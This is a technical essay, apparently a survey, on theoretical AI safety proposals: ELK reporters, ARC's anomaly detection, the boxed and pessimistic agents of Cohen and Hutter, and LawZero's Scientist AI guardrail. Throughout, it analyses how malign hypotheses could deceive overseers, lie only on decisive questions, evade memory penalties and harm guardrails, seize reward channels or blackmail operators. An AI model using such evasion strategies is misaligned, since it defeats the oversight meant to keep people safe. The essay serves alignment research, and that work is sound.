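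A civilization's secret plan would be far harder to recognize in the grid than a glider. The agents might also offer the reporter a shortcut. If they expect someone to train a reporter, they can write answers to its likely questions wherever a simple program would look for them, just as they write their predictions. Because the agents already understand the human language, the reporter could pass them the question and copy their reply without translating anything itself. Their replies would be correct on every training question but false on the important one.

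Christiano and colleagues set aside reporters that fail on a simple trigger, such as one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it answers "banana". They expect regularization, meaning training that favours simpler or more robust solutions, to remove such reporters. This is plausible for an exception added to an otherwise honest reporter, but not for a reporter that relies on agents, who decide for themselves when to lie.

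Their most promising idea for inner agents is to extract what an agent knows without the agent itself. Imitative generalization would search for the agent's world model in a form that people could use. They hope this model is simpler than the whole system, since the system has to contain it. But Christiano pointed out about cautious imitation that a part is not always simpler than the whole. The same is true here, so a search that favours short descriptions could still select the agents instead of their knowledge.

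The appendix on practical measures recommends that anyone who had to use a powerful system with little preparation train many reporters in different ways and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails will most likely report what a human would believe, so even one warning deserves attention. The rule resembles the cautious imitator's, but all these reporters read the same predictor, and if its beliefs are false, honest reporters will agree on a false answer. Agents who control even one reporter could also block good plans by raising false alarms. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails if any reporter has an incentive to report alarming things. They expect their practical measures almost certainly to break down for large models that contain optimizers.

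### From reporters to explanations

In 2021, ARC was most interested in asking why a reporter's answers fit together. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. A simple predictor might represent each of these facts with one neuron, and a strong connection between the two neurons would explain the pattern. A human simulator produces the same pattern by searching for a story that people would find consistent. Training could then favour reporters whose answers fit together for the right reason. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they couldn't yet define "reason".

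ARC's later work developed this idea. A heuristic explanation describes why a model behaves as it does. It is weaker than a proof but can still support an estimate. Mechanistic anomaly detection starts with a heuristic explanation of why the diamond appears on camera in a large set of trusted cases, and raises an alarm if the diamond appears in a new case for a reason the explanation doesn't cover. Nobody has to describe tampering in advance or translate the predictor's concepts into human language.

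This could catch a predictor that deviates once if a different mechanism produces the deviation. Suppose an ordinary world model produces the forecasts in all the trusted cases, and a simulation hypothesis takes over only when a user supplies a very improbable condition. The new forecast then has a different explanation from the trusted ones, so the alarm should go off even if the footage looks normal.

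It is less clear what would happen if malign agents had been making the forecasts from the beginning. They would have chosen to copy the ordinary world in the trusted cases and to depart from it in the false forecast. A coarse explanation would describe both as agents choosing an output, so the false forecast would not look anomalous. The method would need an explanation detailed enough to separate the two motives. It would also need trusted cases in which the agents had no opportunity to deviate and cases in which they did, and users may not know which are which.

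ARC has also worked on low probability estimation, which tries to estimate how often a model will fail when failures are too rare to appear in tests. Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique of the programme, discusses this work. Such estimates could require far fewer cases than waiting for a failure to appear. If a model fails once in a billion cases, testers need about 3 billion random cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. But if the failure requires three independent conditions, each holding once in 1,000 cases, then 10,000 cases would show each condition about ten times. The testers could multiply the three frequencies to estimate the failure rate without ever seeing a failure.

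The assumption of independence is the weak point when the predictor is malign. Suppose the agents deviate when a question is important, the answer will go unchecked, and the users are likely to obey. These conditions could tend to hold together, as in a request to design a successor AI. If they always did, the failure rate would be 1 in 1,000, a million times higher than the estimate that assumes independence. An explanation of how the agents choose when to deviate would make it possible to correct the estimate, but finding that explanation requires understanding the agents.

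An estimate also needs a definition of failure. A program can recognize some bad outputs, such as a command to disable the alarm, but it can't recognize a false forecast about the diamond without knowing the truth, which is what ELK was supposed to supply. The estimate also covers only the kinds of question the testers include. If they leave out the request for a successor AI, a failure rate of one in a billion on everything else doesn't limit how often the predictor fails on that request.

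Still, a valid estimate would bound the chance of failure even if a malign predictor chose when to fail, which neither a good record nor a bound on total error can do. If the probability of failure were at most one in a billion for each of a million questions, including the important ones, the chance of any failure would be at most 1 in 1,000.

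## Boxed, short-sighted and pessimistic agents

Designers can limit how a system uses a predictor's output even if nobody can find out what the predictor has learned. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and a colleague described two reward-seeking agents that take their world models from a very broad prior. The boxed agent counts only the reward it can earn before a door opens. The pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that a plausible world model predicts.

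### An agent in a sealed room

An agent that maximizes reward has a reason to take control of whatever supplies the reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* why this applies to AIXI, the idealized agent that plans with a universal prior. If somebody types AIXI's rewards on a keyboard, AIXI will probably come to believe, correctly, that its reward depends on those keys. If it then finds a way to seize the keyboard and keep everyone away from it, it will do so.

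*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) had already proposed an agent meant to lack this incentive. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator is there to judge answers that no program can judge, not as a safeguard. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps. Each episode also has a time limit.

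The agent chooses its text to maximize reward in the current episode only. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode ends. By then the agent has received all the reward it is trying to maximize, so power outside the room is useless to it.

The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams, and explosives destroy the whole apparatus if air leaks into a vacuum. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford it.

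In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the text. The probability of this is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1.

### How reward could lead back outside

A model can predict every reward correctly and still be wrong about where reward comes from. For example, one model might predict the reward that the operator types, and another the number that the computer stores in a memory cell. Both fit the data equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the cell. But an agent that plans with the second model might trick the operator so that, after he leaves, he starts a process that changes the stored number. The agent has a reason to do this because, in that model, reward for the episode depends on the outside world.

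Cohen and colleagues try to exclude such models with a penalty on memory. Each world model is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ memory cells during an episode. The prior gives it a weight proportional to b^ℓ, where b is between 0 and 1, so every extra cell lowers the weight.

The room can be in only finitely many states, so a model can predict an episode with limited memory. It can update its representation of the outside world between episodes, when memory use isn't penalized, and treat that world as frozen during each episode. An agent that believes the outside world is frozen has no reason to try to influence it. A model that computes how a text changes the outside world, and how that change affects the reward, has to do so during the episode. If this takes 20 more memory cells, a penalty factor of b = 1/2 per cell makes the model about a million times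 less probable, and b = 1/10 makes it 10^20 times less probable.

### The theorems and their assumptions

The results rest on three assumptions.

1. The true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses, with non-zero weight. The prior also has finite entropy, which means that the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty.

2. The room works as intended, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

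3. A model is benign if the reward it predicts for an episode does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Any model that is not benign, but is almost perfectly accurate about everything the agent will see, needs more memory during episodes than a perfectly accurate model does.

The first theorem limits the mentor's work. Write pᵢ for the probability that the mentor leads episode i. Then

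E[Σᵢ pᵢ²] ≤ η H / (w(μ) w(π))

where H is the entropy of the prior, η sets how readily the agent calls on the mentor, and w(μ) and w(π) are the prior weights of the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The sum is finite because the agent has only a finite amount to learn. If pᵢ were i^(−0.6), for example, the mentor would lead about 600 of the first million episodes and never stop altogether.

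Two further theorems show that the agent's predictions converge to the truth, both for the results of the mentor's actions and for the results of its own. The agent therefore eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues expect it to earn far more, but they call this speculation.

The safety theorem also requires the memory assumption. As b approaches zero, the probability that the agent plans only with benign models from some episode onward approaches 1.

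Cohen and colleagues offer a small check of the assumption that larger systems take more memory to model. They looked at ten simulated control tasks from the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of tasks for testing learning agents. For each task, they took the smallest neural network used by any agent that scored above the median. The widest layer had 20 units for a task with 2 state variables and 1,600 for one with 24, but only 8 for a task with 3 and 400 for another task with 24. Most of these networks choose actions and do not model the task, so this is weak evidence. Cohen and colleagues present it only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption further.

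### What "asymptotically" leaves open

The safety theorem gives no estimate of when the agent will settle on benign models. The agent plans with its single most probable model, and a false model can remain the most probable until its predictions fail. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen noted that the number of errors made by a predictor of this kind can grow in proportion to 1/w, where w is the true model's prior weight, as can the number of queries made by the cautious imitator. If w is one in a million, the agent could make around a million mistakes. Cohen considered this worst case unrealistic for ordinary data.

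A stronger memory penalty loosens the worst-case bounds. The theorem requires b close to zero, but a low b also penalizes the true model, which needs memory to represent the room. If the true model needs 1,000 cells, lowering b from 1/2 to 1/4 cuts its prior weight by a factor of roughly 2^1,000. The upper bounds on mistakes and on the mentor's work grow by about the same factor.

Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will be safe much sooner. Episodes led by the mentor can quickly teach it that reward stops when the door opens. This belief is enough to make the agent unambitious, and the agent should learn it long before it can form elaborate plans about a world it never observes directly. That is plausible for an agent that learns only from its own data, but a malign hypothesis contains agents who may know a great deal about the outside world from the beginning.

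### Whether the memory penalty excludes malign hypotheses

The argument for the memory assumption is that an accurate model has to represent the room anyway, so tracking outside events takes extra memory cells. A model could save cells by describing the room slightly less accurately, so the assumption covers only models whose total future error is tiny.

This argument counts against malign hypotheses in which a simulated civilization has to think during an episode, because the program would need enough cells to store the civilization and would incur an enormous penalty. But the civilization can think between episodes instead. The prior can't penalize memory use then, because the true model needs the same memory to keep track of the real outside world.

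Between episodes, the simulated agents can work out whether the next episode matters. They load a false model of the room into the limited memory if it does, and an accurate model of the same size if it doesn't. The malign hypothesis then needs no more memory cells than the true one, so the memory penalty does not affect their relative odds.

In the important episode, the false model might predict a reward of 1 for printing a machine's design. The agent would then print it, and the operator would carry it out of the room. The agents in the hypothesis have goals outside the room, even though the boxed agent does not, and neither the door nor the short horizon restrains them. The false model can still meet the definition of benign if the reward it predicts depends only on the text on the screen.

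Cohen and colleagues think people can fix misleading answers by trial and error, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last answer. They also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside the box unless the operator gives it a high reward, and reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. Both replies are reasonable when the agent is indifferent to the outside world. They are much weaker if someone chose the answer for its effect there, because one episode may be enough to produce that effect.

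The convergence theorems offer more protection than the memory penalty. A false forecast of reward counts against a hypothesis as soon as the operator types the real reward. The mentor's episodes also test hypotheses that predict zero reward for any departure from some policy, such as the hypothesis Leike and Hutter constructed to control AIXI. If the mentor departs from the policy and still earns reward, the hypothesis stops constraining the agent. But either correction may come after the decisive episode.

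### An agent that plans for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is neither confined to a room nor limited to a short horizon, though it discounts future reward. The agent forms a top set of world models by adding them in descending order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then prefers the plan whose lowest expected reward under any model in the set is highest.

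The agent can also leave a decision to a mentor. At each step it randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their weights, and uses them to compute X, the reward it would expect if it acted as the mentor would. It lets the mentor decide if X is greater than Y + Z, where Y is the worst-case value of its own best plan and Z is a random positive number. It also does so whenever Y is zero.

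Suppose the agent can switch on a new control system or keep the old one, and that it gives a malign model 97 percent of the weight and the intended model 3 percent.

| Action | Value in malign model | Value in intended model | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on the new system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.876 | 0.1 |
| Keep the old system | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over the models and switches on the new system. With β at 0.98, the top set contains both models, so the pessimistic agent prefers to keep the old system. With β at 0.95, the top set contains only the malign model, and the agent switches on the new system. Pessimism therefore protects against capture only if β is high enough for the top set to include the intended model.

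Now let β be 0.98 and let Z be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2. If the agent expects the mentor to switch on the new system, it has a 97 percent chance of drawing the malign model, which makes X 0.4 higher than Y. Z is below 0.4 a fifth of the time, so the agent has about a 19 percent chance of handing over to the mentor. The malign model can make the agent consult the mentor, but it can't control what the mentor then decides. If the agent expects the mentor to keep the old system, X equals Y and the agent doesn't consult the mentor.

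The worst-case rule may also help with the keyboard problem. In one plausible model, reward depends on the keys pressed, and in another it depends on the operators' satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its top set would expect little reward from this, because the operators would not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation, not as a proof.

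### The theorem on precedent

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let μ be the true world model and E such an event. Cohen and Hutter define a variant, μ_E, that agrees with μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no data can separate the two, so μ_E keeps a fixed fraction c of μ's weight. If β is high enough, μ_E stays in the top set, and any plan that would cause E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a plan with a positive value or, if there isn't one, hands over to the mentor. This gives

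P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c w(μ))

The guarantee covers the agent's entire lifetime, including its first steps, and nobody has to write down a definition of E. A similar untested exception gave a reward-seeking agent a loophole in the later proof about KL penalties, but here such an exception keeps the agent away from anything new because the agent plans for the worst-case model.

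Cohen and Hutter again assume realizability for both the world and the mentor. They also assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that the hypotheses include every world model computable within certain time and memory limits. Finally, they assume that a program under related limits can determine from the agent's history and next action whether E is happening.

β may have to be very close to 1. Suppose μ has a prior weight of one in a million and c is one in a thousand. To keep the chance of failure to 1 percent, 1 − β must be at most 10^(−11). Letting the mentor act first can raise the weight of μ, and at a weight of one half, 1 − β could be as high as 5 in a million. But this does not remove malign models that have matched μ's predictions. If those models start 20 bits ahead of μ, the weight of μ can't rise above about one in a million.

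The theorem also covers only the step that causes E. Another of Cohen and Hutter's results shows that the agent's earlier steps can still make E likely. A mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more often, so an observer is certain to eventually become 99 percent sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. This would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. For β close enough to 1, the agent is unlikely to make the choice that first takes the observer past 99 percent, so the mentor must usually make it, after the agent's choices have brought the observer close.

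A catastrophe could happen in the same way if the agent takes a series of individually harmless steps that create a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor causes it. Trusting the mentor not to cause a catastrophe when acting alone is therefore not enough. In discussing other methods, Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster.

### What pessimism costs

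In the long run, the pessimistic agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes. They hope the agent will do better than a human mentor, because people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99 percent certain, and an agent with β = 0.99 should exploit those patterns. If 1 − β is 10^(−11), the agent might exploit only patterns that are certain to about one part in a hundred billion.

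The agent also avoids good events that have no precedent. The first use of a new medicine is as unprecedented as a catastrophe, so the agent will probably leave it to the mentor. A malign model with only 3 percent of the weight can also block a useful plan if it is in the top set and gives that plan a value of zero. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

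### The two agents compared

| Question | Boxed agent | Pessimistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| What would a malign hypothesis need to do? | Be the most probable model during one important episode | Help keep the true model and its variants out of the top set, or steer the agent through steps that have precedents |
| Which assumption blocks it? | Realizability, but only eventually; the memory assumption blocks only models that reward effects outside | Realizability, with enough weight on the true model for the chosen β |
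| What happens if the assumption fails? | The agent may print harmful text or, without the memory assumption, plan to act outside | The agent may cause something unprecedented without asking |
| Has anyone built or tested a computable version? | The papers describe no working version, only the check on memory use | The paper gives an algorithm that is practical only for very simple sets of models, and no test |

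The pessimistic agent's algorithm looks a limited number of steps ahead and considers every possible history of that length. If reward is discounted by 1 percent per step and the plan's value has to be accurate to 0.01, the algorithm looks 459 steps ahead. With two actions, two possible rewards and nothing else to observe, it considers about 10^276 histories for each decision.

Both agents have to model the whole world, including their own computers. Cohen suggests a way to avoid this in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. As long as the walls of the computer don't break, a model of the world outside the computer predicts just as well as a model of everything, so the agent doesn't have to fit inside the world it models.

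This doesn't help if the world outside contains other agents of the same kind. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment it considers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that many ideal boxed agents might share one mentor. A similar mismatch could then arise, because each agent's environment would depend on the others' choices. Wyeth and Hutter favour a version of AIXI whose hypotheses can consult an oracle about programs, partly because a real program could approximate that agent more closely the longer it ran. They still consider its reliance on unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

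The pessimistic agent assigns each plan the lowest value given by any hypothesis in its top set, much as the cautious imitator does with the probabilities of actions. Researchers have also applied this kind of caution to a Bayesian oracle that seeks no reward and only estimates the risk of harm.

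## The Scientist AI predictor and its safety theorem

The pessimistic agent still seeks reward, and only its worst-case rule restrains it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants the most powerful part of an AI system to pursue no goals. "If we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety", he told 80,000 Hours in April 2026. He is scientific director of LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that is developing a predictor called Scientist AI.

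The design dates from the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In 2026, Bengio and the LawZero team published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which adds a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the Scientist AI predictor but does not supply a finished algorithm.

### From raw text to a guarded answer

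The system works in four stages.

1. Software rewrites every source as a record. Measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a claim with a source and a date, such as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward".

2. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that might account for the records. For each recorded claim, one of them must be that the claim is true. Users can then ask whether the claim is true, and not just what a person would say about it.

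3. Training pushes the predictor Q towards a target posterior Pₙ, which is a prior P₀ updated on the n records. The loss is zero only if Q gives the same answers as Pₙ.

4. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would raise the chance of a harmful event H, which the designers specify. If so, it withholds the answer.

In the third stage, nothing is allowed to reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers must not even choose between saved versions of Q based on how well things went after people used them. They can add any effects they later observe to the data for a new training run, as ordinary records.

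The LawZero team calls this property consequence invariance and defines it using relabellings of the future that leave the prior unchanged. In one example, a marker moves left or right at random, and published forecasts influence its direction. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically cannot steer the marker to a point 5 steps to the right of its current position. It could still steer the marker to the centre, because that goal is symmetric.

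The guardrail calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold))

where c is the context and logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold λ. With λ = 1, this happens when releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. The rule assumes that silence is the safe option, which may be false in an emergency.

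### Published answers as interventions

The "do" in the formula means the system treats its own published answer as an intervention, so the answer can change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. If a newspaper announces a 90 percent chance of a bank run, the predictor should expect nervous depositors but not infer that the bank was already weak.

The code around the predictor, called the scaffold, looks for an answer q that is a fixed point:

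q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Here y is the statement and x is the context the user supplies. If there are several fixed points, the scaffold chooses one by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, it could publish 10 percent rather than 90. If there is no fixed point, it picks a value that is close to being one.

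This also means that publishing an answer gives no extra weight to the hypothesis that a simulator produced the data. But the predictor does condition on the user's context x in the ordinary way, so a request for an astonishing research paper can still favour malign hypotheses.

The guardrail also offers some protection against manipulators in the real world, such as Dr Nefarious. If the predictor foresees that publishing a correct forecast about him would cause harm, the guardrail blocks the forecast.

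### Theorem 5.26

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The limit applies to the whole period of use, not to each answer.

The LawZero team sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

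P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. This bound holds because, after training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C · R, so the average over the bands is too. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and the LawZero team says that neither can be computed directly in practice.

The case for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. The paper imagines a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that has to misjudge 100 critical turns in each of 100 users' conversations. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

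0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

The paper warns that the theorem does not assume the errors are independent, and that R is the true share, whatever its value. If all 10,000 errors had one common cause, and that cause were present in 1 percent of predictors, R would be 1 percent.

An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, which treats a predictor's errors as a random direction in a space of d dimensions, m of which matter for the harm. If d is 1,000,000 and m is 10,000, an average of 1 percent of the squared error falls on the harmful dimensions, and the chance that this share reaches 2 percent is at most about 10^(−850). The estimate can be badly wrong if the harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss.

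The argument for a small C is that training has no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Testers can look for dangerous predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, though the claim would remain unproven if they found none.

This reasoning is weakest when a single answer is enough to cause harm. A false claim that a new AI design is safe might take two errors, one in the answer and one in the guardrail's estimate. If the errors are independent and each has a 1 percent chance, the share is 1 in 10,000, and a C of 1,000 would raise the bound to 10 percent. The LawZero team restricts its argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones.

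### Where a malign prior enters

The theorem covers a predictor that gives a hidden malicious agent more weight than Pₙ does, because that predictor departs from its target. It does not cover weight that Pₙ itself gives the agent, because a predictor that exactly reproduces a captured posterior has zero loss.

The paper states that its guarantee is relative to Pₙ and that the theorems do not establish whether Pₙ identifies the relevant hazards. It requires a neutral prior and a dataset that nobody has selected to cause harm. Its example of a neutral prior favours causal models with short descriptions and allows these models to be programs of any length, which makes it close to the universal prior in Christiano's argument.

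The LawZero team expects models that could support a difficult harmful plan to make up a small part of such a prior. Christiano's argument does not require many such models, because one short program can outweigh a vast number of long ones.

Two of the paper's other requirements don't exclude such a program. One is that the future must follow the same causal mechanisms as the past. This counts against a copy of the intended hypothesis with an exception for one future question, but agents in a simulated universe can change their behaviour without any change in its laws. The other is consequence invariance. The paper proves that Pₙ has this property, but the relabellings are defined to leave the prior unchanged, so the proof works for any prior and a captured posterior would have the property too.

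The paper defines danger by using the posterior Pₙ to measure how much a predictor raises the chance of harm. A posterior captured on questions about harm could therefore count as safe by its own estimates, though the paper does not draw this conclusion.

Suppose that, under the ordinary hypothesis, the probability of harm is 50 percent if the system releases an answer and one in a million if it doesn't. With λ at 1, there are two ways a malign hypothesis can cause the system to release the answer.

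The malign hypothesis can hide the danger by predicting a one-in-a-million chance of harm in both cases. This is hard to do successfully, because even a small weight on the ordinary hypothesis makes the predicted odds of harm many times higher. To succeed, the malign hypothesis would need more than 99.9996 percent of the weight, a lead of about 18 bits.

It can instead predict a 50 percent chance of harm whether or not the answer is released. Releasing the answer then seems to make little difference, and about 54 percent of the weight is enough. Anyone who looked at the forecasts would see a chance of harm above 25 percent even if the system stayed silent, but the guardrail checks only the difference between the two cases.

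The paper separately assumes that Pₙ would be safe to use behind the guardrail, partly to address cases where many individually acceptable answers add up to serious harm. But the paper measures that safety with Pₙ too, so a captured posterior could satisfy the assumption and still cause harm in reality. More computing power would not help, since it brings Q closer to Pₙ.

### The paper's replies

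In an appendix, the LawZero team considers what would happen if a malicious agent dominated the posterior, and gives two reasons not to worry. First, users could discover the agent by asking the predictor to explain its data. Second, a posterior that correctly models a malicious agent would predict that the agent will do harm, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

The second reason holds for agents who act in our world, such as a hacker or Dr Nefarious, but not for simulators. The simulators' hypothesis predicts what they will show the predictor next, and they can show it a world in which the answer did no harm. The real harm happens outside their simulation, where that hypothesis makes no predictions.

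The first reason depends on what users ask. In the paper's framework, each causal model determines the truth of every statement, so a malign model could make the statement "a simulator produced these records" false. Users could instead ask how probable the model itself is, since the framework treats each model as a statement that can be true or false. An honest predictor would report the model's high weight, but somebody would still have to read its program and recognize what it contains.

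The reply on ELK has a similar strength and weakness. The Explainer must give its reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns each one a probability that contributes to the final answer. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should therefore increase the loss. The paper concedes that the network may hold beliefs it cannot put into words. Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* accepts that such a system may withhold knowledge but argues that its confident answers can be trusted. As in the vault example, though, honesty does not help if the posterior itself is captured.

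### A bound that uses the most cautious credible hypothesis

The earlier paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) deals with this more directly. It compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The others could outvote that member, but if the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, it can't underestimate the true risk.

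In the mathematical version, the committee is the cautious imitator's top set, which again admits more hypotheses as α shrinks. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If α < δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and in every context,

P(H | truth) ≤ max P(H | τ), taken over all hypotheses τ in the top set

This holds even if the data are not independent samples. For independent samples, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler version that uses only the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. With enough data, the harm this hypothesis predicts is an upper limit on the true risk, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much data is enough.

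The top-set bound would fix both weaknesses in the example. If the malign hypothesis holds 97 percent of the weight and the ordinary one 3 percent, an α of 0.01 puts both in the top set. The bound on harm is then at least 50 percent, whatever the malign hypothesis predicts, and a guardrail that rejects any action above a fixed level of risk would withhold the answer. But if the true hypothesis trails by 30 bits, α must be about one in a billion or lower to include it.

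The drawbacks are the same as those of the cautious imitator and the pessimistic agent. Any hypothesis in the top set, malign or merely wrong, can block an action by predicting harm, and users have to choose α without knowing w.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The machine exploded if a payout was too high, ending the game. Players had up to 25 turns and began with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, one of which was true. For a 95 percent guarantee, α would have to be below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, guardrails with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward, while guardrails with α close to 1 rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

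The bound can also help when someone might tamper with the records. One hypothesis might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. Their relative weight stays the same as long as the records are correct. If the records become false, the evidence favours the second hypothesis, even though it is wrong. With a small enough α, both hypotheses are very likely to remain in the top set until the first false record, so a guardrail that counts tampering as harm might prevent the tampering.

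The paper leaves open how to find the most cautious credible hypothesis efficiently and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a neural network that only approximates the bound.

### Public claims and outside criticism

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's public announcement of the 2026 theorem, says that the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". The theorem supports this claim only for danger as measured by Pₙ, and only if C · R is small, which the LawZero team argues informally.

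*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the earlier design, objects that a predictor without goals can still give dangerous advice. If asked how to cure cancer, the predictor might describe how to build an AI agent that would do so. The guardrail is meant to catch such an answer, provided its estimate of the harm is sound.

The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, since many causal stories fit the same observations. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to supply, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that a system built this way would only index what people already know. In the 2026 design, the scaffold can search databases and run simulations, and the predictor can use the results in its answers, but it is not rewarded for what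 those actions achieve. The records can also include experiments people have carried out.

*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. In its example, an AI agent proposes a software patch and the predictor estimates the consequences of installing it. Engineers could also run the patch on an isolated computer first. If a captured posterior had led the predictor to wrongly rate the patch as safe, that test might reveal the error, because its result would not depend on the predictor's prior.
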